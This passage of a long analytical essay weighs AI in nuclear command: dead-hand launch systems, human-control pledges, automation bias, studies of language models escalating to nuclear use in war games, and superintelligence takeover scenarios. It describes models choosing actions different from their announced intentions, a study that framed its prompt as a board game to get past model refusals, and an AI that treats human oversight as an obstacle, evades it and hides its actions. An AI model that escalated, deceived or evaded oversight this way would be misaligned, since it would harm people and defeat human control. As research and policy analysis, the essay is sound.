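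A dead hand would also give enemies a new target. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a hacker could use one to start a war between two rivals, or that a state could disable its enemy's before a first strike. A country that relied on a dead hand might be easier to attack than one that relied on submarine crews.

These objections are weaker for a country with a small arsenal and no dependable submarines. North Korea is the clearest example, since South Korea has openly planned to strike its leaders in a war. A 2022 North Korean law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system for its nuclear weapons. The law doesn't mention computers, and it could mean that officers have standing orders to fire. But it shows that at least one government wants its enemies to believe killing its leader would not prevent retaliation.

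### Are automated threats more frightening?

A government might also automate launch to win a crisis that it started. Nuclear powers have trouble making believable threats against one another, because carrying out a threat would invite devastating retaliation. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such standoffs to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A launch computer could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because it would follow its program even when launching was suicidal.

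Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with survey experiments in the United Kingdom. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia is still under Vladimir Putin and has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the UK and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

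Participants read one of two endings. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's red line, and said whether they would support crossing it. They also estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake.

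The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. The second, in February 2024, had about 1,060 and left out the sentences about who had the final say, since a real system might include an override. The third, in October 2024, had 117 members of Parliament (MPs). Because that sample was small, each MP read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
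|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia carries out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% either way) |
| Support for crossing the red line | Lower | No significant change | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of nuclear use by mistake | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

Automation made the threat more credible to the public but not to the politicians. In the first experiment, the share of people strongly opposed to crossing the red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Even so, 42% to 47% of participants supported crossing it, depending on the version they read.

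The MPs' answers are harder to explain, since they thought both threats equally likely to be carried out but were less willing to defy the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or the MPs may have thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down from a computer. The experiment couldn't show which explanation was right.

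The two researchers had also expected automation to hurt Russia by making the public more hostile. Automation had no significant effect on how threatening people found Russia, or on their views of military spending and nuclear disarmament. But people already saw Russia as a serious threat when Putin kept control, so their answers had little room to change.

The experiments measured how people react to a threat, but a leader considering one would also have to accept the risk of a nuclear war that nobody could call off. Participants also knew for certain that the system was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether the threat was a bluff. If that government took even an unproven claim seriously, a leader could get some of the benefit by announcing an automated system without building one. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that the incentive to automate is somewhat limited, based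 on the answers about credibility from the MPs, the participants whose views matter most to policy.

### Why leaders might refuse

AI Frontiers' commentary argues that no government is likely ever to delegate the launch decision, mainly for political reasons. Leaders who would never let an AI pick a Supreme Court justice would hardly let one make the most important decision of their lives. Voters would object too, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time." Authoritarian leaders want to share power even less. In China, the authority to order a nuclear launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party.

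The commentary also finds little military need to automate nuclear launch. AI helps armed forces find and attack moving targets quickly, and American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. But nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. A study of over 9,000 AI projects for which the Chinese military publicly sought proposals found none that used AI for nuclear decisions. In March 2026, the commander of US nuclear forces called AI integral to the command's work but described it as a way to analyze large amounts of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

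The remaining reasons are the lack of training data, discussed earlier, and the difficulty of building AI that an enemy can't deceive with false data.

The political argument is persuasive while the leader is alive, but much weaker for a dead hand, which would take over only after the leader had died. Such a system would extend a leader's power instead of giving it away, and even Soviet leaders, who guarded their authority closely, accepted Perimeter. The Chinese evidence is also limited, because a military is unlikely to advertise its most secret project. If new weapons leave leaders with less than ten minutes to decide, as the same commentary warns, Lowther and McGiffin's case for automation is stronger.

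### Promises to keep people in control

In 2022, ahead of a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France jointly promised to keep people in control of all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. This covers the information that leaders receive as well as the launch itself. In November 2024, China and the United States, under President Joe Biden, promised human control only over "the decision to use nuclear weapons." In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, Congress also called for a human in the loop. Russia has made no comparable pledge, according to Schwartz and Horowitz.

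In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, but it isn't legally binding. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address these risks.

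The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine states that voted against it: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

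Most of these governments objected to the text or the forum. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, the United Kingdom and France complained that the resolution ignored the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan thought the text left out other risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their command systems. Three of the countries that voted no had already promised human control in 2022, so a vote against the resolution is poor evidence that a government plans to automate launch.

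India made a stronger statement in October 2026, when its representative told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans," according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). In December, 75 countries at a review conference for the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

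### The Shenzhen summit

The largest nuclear powers discussed a joint commitment to human control over nuclear use before Presidents Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Diário de Notícias' *China, EUA e Rússia negoceiam acordo sobre uso de IA*. Russia was more cautious than China about formal limits on AI in nuclear systems.

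Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which the three countries' leaders released on November 19, mentions neither AI nor human control. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. In the last point, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their countries had already endorsed that sentence, together with France and the United Kingdom, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) noted that the leaders gave no time frame for the dialogue and announced no arms-control commitments.

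Trump and Xi reached a spoken understanding about AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions." A nuclear launch would surely count as one. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

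### What an unverified promise is worth

No inspector checks whether states keep these promises. Inspectors can count missiles and silos, but the difference between a launch system that requires an officer's approval and one that doesn't could be a few lines of code in a country's most secret computers. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes a growing consensus that machines must never replace human judgment in nuclear launches, but finds no agreed definitions or ways to hold a government accountable.

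A promise that a government can break in secret should change an outsider's estimate only slightly. Suppose that 5% of governments in a certain position intend to automate launch. If 95% of the governments with no such intention would promise human control, and 80% of those planning to automate would make the same promise to hide their plans, then the probability that a government that has promised is planning to automate is

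(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.042

The promise lowers the estimate from 5% to about 4.2%. The percentages are made up, but the drop will be similarly small whenever a dishonest government is almost as likely to make the promise as an honest one. If inspections deterred all but 10% of dishonest governments from making the promise, the estimate would fall to about 0.6%.

Promises can also change what governments do, because officials can cite them when opposing a dangerous project and a leader who openly broke one would face diplomatic consequences. Those consequences matter most for the kind of threat Schwartz and Horowitz studied, because a government has to announce an automated system to frighten anyone with it. A dead hand built to reassure a country's own leaders can stay secret, as Perimeter did, so the lack of inspections matters more for that kind of system.

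The historical record doesn't settle the probability either. Today's nuclear powers have had their weapons for a total of about 500 country-years, and none is publicly known to have completely automated launch. If that is accurate, we can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.6% per country per year. At that upper limit, the chance that at least one of the nine countries would automate launch within 20 years would be about two in three. Although the record alone can't establish it, the true figure is probably much lower, given how many countries have submarines and leaders who want to keep control.

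A low probability wouldn't necessarily move automated launch down the ranking. Suppose that such a system would add one percentage point to the annual chance of a war that directly killed 360 million people, the largest toll in the scenarios discussed earlier. If there were a 5% chance that a country had the system running, the added risk would be

0.05 × 0.01 × 360 million = 180,000 expected deaths a year

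The chance that the system existed would have to be about 1 in 400,000 for the expected toll to fall to nine deaths a year, the number killed in the South African gun accident. None of the evidence about leaders' motives or promises could justify that much confidence that the system doesn't exist.

The result is much more sensitive to how dangerous the system would be. If it added only 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of war, the expected toll would be 1,800 deaths a year, close to the number killed by landmines and other leftover explosives. If its builders were right that a dead hand lets leaders wait out a false alarm, it could reduce the risk of war.

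## Does human approval remove the danger?

A person who must approve every launch can stop a machine from starting a nuclear war by itself, but could still order a strike because of the machine's mistake. Most known existing or planned uses of AI in nuclear systems are decision support, which leaves the formal decision to people. Shanahan's scheme ranks decision support below armed weapons, which makes sense only if officers and leaders would catch the software's mistakes.

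American early-warning systems already detect and track missiles partly automatically, and people interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects to add AI. Neither would let a machine launch anything. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wants software that combines satellite, radar and intelligence data and finds connections that analysts might miss. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile.

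### From the sensor to the president

An error can start in the sensor data. Sunlight or a faulty part can produce a signal that looks like an attack, as in the Cold War false alarms, and an enemy could also fake one. Johnson (2022) warns in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* that attackers could use AI to generate synthetic data realistic enough to fool pattern-recognition software. An officer who sees only a marker on a map can't tell that the sensor reading behind it was unusual.

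Software then classifies the signal. Chatham House distinguishes rule-based programs, which apply fixed rules, from neural networks, which learn patterns from data and may reach conclusions nobody can explain. An engineer can find out which rule a rule-based program applied, but an officer using a neural network may get only a label and a confidence score. The network would also have learned mostly from peacetime data, so it could misread the unusual military activity of a crisis.

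The next step is a summary or recommendation, which can hide an earlier error. Suppose the classifier's output is a 60% chance of an attack and the summary reads "probable attack." That is accurate, but the reader no longer sees the 40% chance that there is no attack. If two databases received the same faulty signal, the summary might also list it as two separate confirmations.

Finally, a leader has minutes to decide. The leader can question a general, but the general may have read the same summary. To find a mistake in it, someone would have to check the original data, as NORAD's officers did in 1979, and a military that relies on software may have fewer people who can do this quickly. Time pressure also gives the first recommendation more influence. AI Frontiers notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals in the Cuban Missile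 Crisis came in its early days, and officials had time to discard them.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission), such as by ordering a launch because of a false warning, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert (an error of omission). The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to trust it.

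In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an airplane was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. Participants then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. A moderate background in AI seems to have made people more willing to defer to it, although switching was sometimes the right choice.

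There is less evidence from soldiers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They analyzed the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for civilians.

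Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets accepted its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI. The future officers did much better than the civilians, but they still accepted some wrong answers that they had the means to spot.

The rate in a nuclear command post could be higher or lower. The experiment's AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a working warning system would usually be right. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5%) as when it was described as still in testing (4.6%). It is sensible to trust a tested system more, but every program in a nuclear command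 post would presumably have passed extensive testing. On the other hand, warning officers work in teams and rehearse their procedures, and the stakes give them a strong reason to doubt an alarm, as Petrov did.

Cadets and civilians both failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, but the figure may overstate distrust. The number of trials they analyzed is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% may include people who already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. Distrust could be dangerous too, for instance if officers ignored software that correctly identified a false alarm. The crew of the *Vincennes* made a similar mistake in 1988 when they disregarded correct data from their ship.

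Evidence from actual wars is disputed. Israel used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search databases for suspected militants. Chatham House cites reports that it had a high error rate and that operators had too little time to check its output. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to check were probably wrong, and that the strikes reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders accepted. If so, more careful operators would not have solved the problem, because the commanders had set the standard. In February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. Agahi cites it as a warning against relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

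### Language models in nuclear war games

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could write the summaries and recommendations that leaders read, so researchers have tested how these models behave in simulated crises. In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, now-obsolete models ran fictional countries. Most of them escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

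The best-known recent study is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, loosely based on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced its intended action. It then chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war, and its choice could differ from its announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

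AI Frontiers reported that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time," but Payne's figure is a share of games, not of decisions. In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself, and neither side did more than hint at using nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signaling in 95% of games, which can be as little as announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration.

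Even the 95% for tactical use may overstate how often a nuclear weapon went off. The category includes every option above a limited strike, and two of those are threats: targeting cities while demanding surrender, and preparing a strategic strike as a final warning. Accidents also contributed to the figure, because whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of raising it by one to three steps, which could turn a threat into a strike.

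The share of individual decisions at this level was much lower. Payne counts 28 such choices made before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had also made one on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or about 11%.

| Level reached or exceeded | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 100% of games | 100% | 93% |
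| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 never chose strategic nuclear war, although the bottom row makes it look the most reckless. It reached that level twice, both times because an accident escalated a lower choice. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war once. Time pressure strongly affected GPT-5.2, which reached the tactical level in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. No model made a concession, although eight of the 30 options were concessions.

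The rules encouraged this behavior, because a side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and won the game by gaining enough of it. In one scenario, the models were also told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. The rules don't explain everything, since the three models behaved differently under them. But the results are a poor estimate of how often a model would advise a real president to strike.

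Models were far more restrained when they had no opponent and no score to win. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 76 crisis scenarios written by experts. Each model recommended one of five actions: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times. They collected about 380,000 answers, including answers to questions on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, but recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

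The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the crisis questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. Two officers could therefore ask the same program the same question and receive very different advice. Consistency wouldn't guarantee safety, though, because the most consistent model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also recommended nuclear use most often.

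Small changes in instructions can matter even more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese runs. Telling it to reason only in English raised the English figure to 93%. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every version, but Touchent had designed the exercise so that launching always won, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Touchent also presented the exercise as a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use.

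None of these three studies shows how AI advice would affect a real leader. The models in Payne's games made the decisions themselves, and no person reviewed their choices. None of the studies gave the same scenarios to human experts, so we can't tell whether people would have escalated less. Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison in 2024, using a game about an imaginary conflict between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. They found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. A military would also give its software different instructions, secret documents and access to other tools, any of which could make it more or less cautious than the models in these studies.

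AI Frontiers argues that political leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgment. That seems likely if a program openly recommends a nuclear strike. The argument is less reassuring if the program gives a leader a mistaken summary, which could shape the leader's judgment without looking like advice.

### The case that AI makes warning safer

The strongest argument for AI in early warning is that people and older computers already make dangerous mistakes. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, then check the result against other sensors. It could also look for unusual readings that indicate a broken sensor. A program that monitored the whole warning system might have detected within seconds that the changing missile counts of June 1980 came from a fault.

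Faster analysis could also give leaders the extra time that Chatham House hopes for. They have to decide before the missile lands, so identifying it sooner leaves them longer to choose a response. Johnson likewise thinks a clearer picture of events could be stabilizing. Better information could especially help a government that fears a surprise attack and might otherwise assume one had begun.

However, militaries don't always use the time saved by faster analysis to think for longer. In the 2026 war with Iran, American commanders used AI to get targeting information in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped them attack faster. Johnson warns that AI could also help commanders detect an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike and attack first, which would start the war sooner.

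A program that removes most false alarms could also make the remaining ones more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false alarm reaches a leader once every ten years and the leader has a 1 in 1,000 chance of responding with a launch. The annual chance of a mistaken launch is then 0.01%. Software that filters out 90% of false alarms would reduce this to 0.001% if leaders treated the remaining alarms as before. But if leaders trusted the software so much that their chance of launching rose to 1 in 100 per false alarm, the annual risk would return to 0.01%.

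Some extra trust would be reasonable. In the earlier example, only about 1 alarm in 100 was real. If the filter never rejected a real attack, it would raise that share to about 1 in 11, but the other 10 alarms would still be false. It would therefore be safer to use AI to cast doubt on warnings than to confirm them. A filter might wrongly dismiss a real attack, but a country with missiles hidden in submarines could still retaliate later.

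### Comparing decision support with automated launch

Decision support is probably less dangerous than automated launch in any one country, because a person might catch an error. But governments are much more likely to adopt it. The table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the ranking. Like the earlier example of automated launch, it assumes a war that directly kills 360 million people.

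| System | Chance that a country uses it | Change in the annual chance of war | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated launch | 5% | +1 percentage point | 180,000 more |
| Decision support that often misleads | 90% | +0.1 points | 324,000 more |
| Decision support that rarely misleads | 90% | +0.01 points | 32,400 more |
| Decision support that catches false alarms | 90% | −0.1 points | 324,000 fewer |

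In the second row, decision support is a tenth as dangerous as automated launch, but a country is 18 times as likely to use it, so its expected harm is nearly twice as high. At these adoption rates, decision support ranks higher whenever it is more than one-eighteenth as dangerous as automated launch.

The calculation treats each country separately, so it could understate the danger if rivals both use such software. In Johnson's fictional crisis over Taiwan, an American program recommends a show of force, a Chinese program classifies the response as preparation for an attack, and leaders on both sides approve each step. A limited nuclear war follows within about 90 minutes of a collision at sea. Payne's games showed a similar pattern, with opponents backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

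Nobody has measured whether decision-support software raises or lowers the chance of war, so the software can't have a single place in the ranking. Software that flags a broken sensor for officers who still see the original data could rank below a gun turret, since it might save lives overall. A program that gives a confident summary to a president who has no time or staff to check it could rank close to automated launch. The ranking depends on how people use the software, which is why the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards.

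## Would a superintelligence be riskier than automated nuclear weapons?

A superintelligence that people couldn't control would probably do more harm than an automated nuclear launch, because it could permanently end humanity's prospects, while a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Whether it is also the greater risk depends on how likely people are to lose control of it and on how much future generations count. In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, participants rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause human extinction. But experts put both risks seven or eight times as high as skilled forecasters did.

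### Is a superintelligence a weapon?

*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) distinguishes two ways an artificial superintelligence (ASI) could be involved in war. In ASI-enabled warfare, a state uses an ASI to seek global domination. In ASI-directed warfare, the ASI seeks domination for itself.

ASI-enabled warfare is a form of military automation, because a government that let a superintelligence plan campaigns, break into enemy networks and steer drones would be automating work its officers do now. A superintelligence fighting for itself falls outside military automation because it would be a party to the war, much like an enemy state.

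The main reason to fear a superintelligence is that nobody could correct it, but this applies mostly when it acts for itself. A state that had real control of one could switch it off. The rest of the world would still face a very powerful enemy, and the result could be just as permanent. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survives.

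A state could also lose control of a superintelligence it had put in charge of its forces. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which an American AGI takes over all US national security and homeland defense systems in May 2030. Within 12 hours, its Chinese counterpart judges it a near-certain threat and attacks. The two systems destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, returning humanity to the seventeenth century overnight. Neither system can harm people directly in this scenario, but the seventeenth-century world fed only about 600 million people, so most of today's 8 billion would presumably starve. That death toll would exceed the worst nuclear estimate, but the survivors could rebuild.

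The most dangerous kind of superintelligence would not be anyone's weapon, so the claim that only a superintelligence would be a riskier form of military automation than automated nuclear weapons is easier to defend as a claim about hazards in general.

### Correction, copies and speed

Automated launch has a very high damage potential, in Scharre's sense, but the damage has a limit because the computer can do nothing more once it has fired its country's missiles. An uncontrolled superintelligence might have no such limit. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, describes how a highly capable system with goals unlike ours might treat human oversight as an obstacle, get around it, and then change the Earth's environment on a huge scale, killing everyone out of indifference.

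A superintelligence could also act in many ways at once, such as hacking computers, persuading people and designing weapons, and a defense against one of these would do little against the others. A launch computer, by contrast, can only launch missiles, so an engineer could make it harmless by cutting its link to them. If a superintelligence ran as thousands of copies, they would all share any flaw in its goals, just as identical drones share a flaw in their software.

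Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related argument about probability. They list five routes by which AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm:

- An AGI with the wrong goals seizes power.
- People use an obedient AGI to dominate the world.
- States go to war to stop a rival from building AGI.
- Rapid advances disrupt one social system after another until society collapses.
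- People gradually hand over power to AI systems, each of which does what its users want.

These routes rest on different assumptions, so someone who rejects one has little reason to reject the rest. If each had a 2% chance of happening, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096

or nearly 10%. The 2% is made up, and not all of these routes need a superintelligence that resists correction. But automated launch has only one main route to disaster, a launch that nobody should have made.

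Automated nuclear launch could cause a catastrophe faster than a superintelligence, and is more likely to do so by accident. A single false signal could make a launch computer start a war that killed hundreds of millions of people within hours. A takeover by a superintelligence would probably involve more steps and leave more time for someone to notice, unless the system was good at hiding its actions.

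### RAND's test of extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American think tank known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, examined whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change. In his Scientific American essay *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team's leader, Michael Vermeer, explains that they started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

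They concluded that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. An automated launch system would have even less destructive power because it would control only one country's weapons, though other countries might fire back.

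Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly 100% of those infected, and that an AI could spread it around the world quickly. The AI would then have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves.

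The team also judged that ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could make the planet uninhabitable.

These results support placing a superintelligence above nuclear autonomy on severity, because the two methods that might kill everyone don't involve nuclear weapons. But Vermeer stresses that neither could happen by accident and that both would be immensely difficult. An AI would need to

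- adopt extinction as an objective,
- gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants,
- persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing, and
- keep working after society had collapsed and nobody was left to maintain it.

The team concluded that an AI that didn't meet every one of these conditions would fail. The conditions are not independent, because a superintelligence would almost by definition be good at persuasion, which would help it gain control of factories. Requiring that the AI aim to kill everyone may also be too strict, because a system that altered the atmosphere for some other purpose could do so too. Operating without people looks like the hardest condition to meet, since today's power stations and chip factories need many human workers.

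### Taking control without killing everyone

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from a group called the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that RAND studied the wrong event. Conquerors seldom kill all their subjects. In 1940, the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. At the same ratio, about 1 million deaths would be enough to make the world's 8 billion people surrender. An AI in control could then cause extinction by any method, over any length of time. The reply also criticizes RAND for not explaining why an advanced AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND studied.

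The Dutch example is weaker than it looks. German troops had already invaded the country, so the bombing alone did not defeat it, and the occupation ended after five years because other countries kept fighting. A superintelligence that controlled the whole world would have no outside enemies to end its rule, which makes permanent control more plausible. But it would first have to subdue every country, including the nine with nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a state that won a race to AGI could completely dominate the losers.

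A commenter objected that the reply had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately studied only extinction. That is a fair defense of RAND, but a permanent loss of control also matters for the ranking, so RAND's results cover only part of what makes a superintelligence dangerous. The Observatory admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

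### How much worse is extinction?

If only people alive today count, extinction would be about 1.6 times as bad as the worst nuclear war, killing about 8 billion people rather than the 5 billion in the highest estimate discussed earlier. The more likely of the two would then usually be the greater risk. For example, a 2% chance of such a war means 100 million expected deaths, more than the 80 million from a 1% chance of extinction.

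If little soot reached the stratosphere and the war killed only 360 million people, extinction would kill about 22 times as many. The war would then have to be about 22 times as likely as extinction to do as much expected harm.

Future generations can make the gap much larger, because extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. Suppose that *F* is the number of future people and *r* is the chance that civilization never recovers from a nuclear war. The severity of each event, in lives lost or prevented, is then

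extinction = 8 billion + F

nuclear war = 5 billion + r × F

| Future people | Extinction compared with nuclear war, if recovery is certain | If there is a 1% chance of no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1.6 times as bad | 1.6 times |
| 100 billion | 22 times | 18 times |
| 10 trillion | 2,000 times | 95 times |

If 10 trillion people would live in the future and civilization were certain to recover from a nuclear war, a 0.01% chance of extinction would outweigh a 10% chance of nuclear war. But even a small chance that civilization never recovers narrows the gap a great deal. If that chance is *r*, extinction is at most 1 ÷ *r* times as bad as nuclear war, however large the future population, so a 1% chance of no recovery limits the ratio to 100. An analyst who cares mainly about the distant future should therefore compare how likely each hazard is to ruin that future, and can almost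 ignore the immediate death toll.

People disagree about whether to count future generations. Some philosophers hold that a person who never exists loses nothing, which would return the ratio to 1.6. Counting a huge future population can also put almost any speculative hazard at the top of the ranking. A hazard with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 10 trillion lives would have an expected loss of 10 million lives, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from zero.

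The calculation also fits extinction better than a permanent loss of control. If people survived under a superintelligence, there would still be future generations, and the harm would depend on what their lives were like. Grey and Segerie emphasize a different reason to give irreversible disasters extra weight, which is that humanity can't learn from them and build better safeguards afterward.

### What forecasters expect

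The most useful probability estimates come from people who considered both AI and nuclear weapons under the same definitions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future). A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

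The table gives the median estimates for the period up to 2100. The AI figures come from Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, and the nuclear figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
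| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

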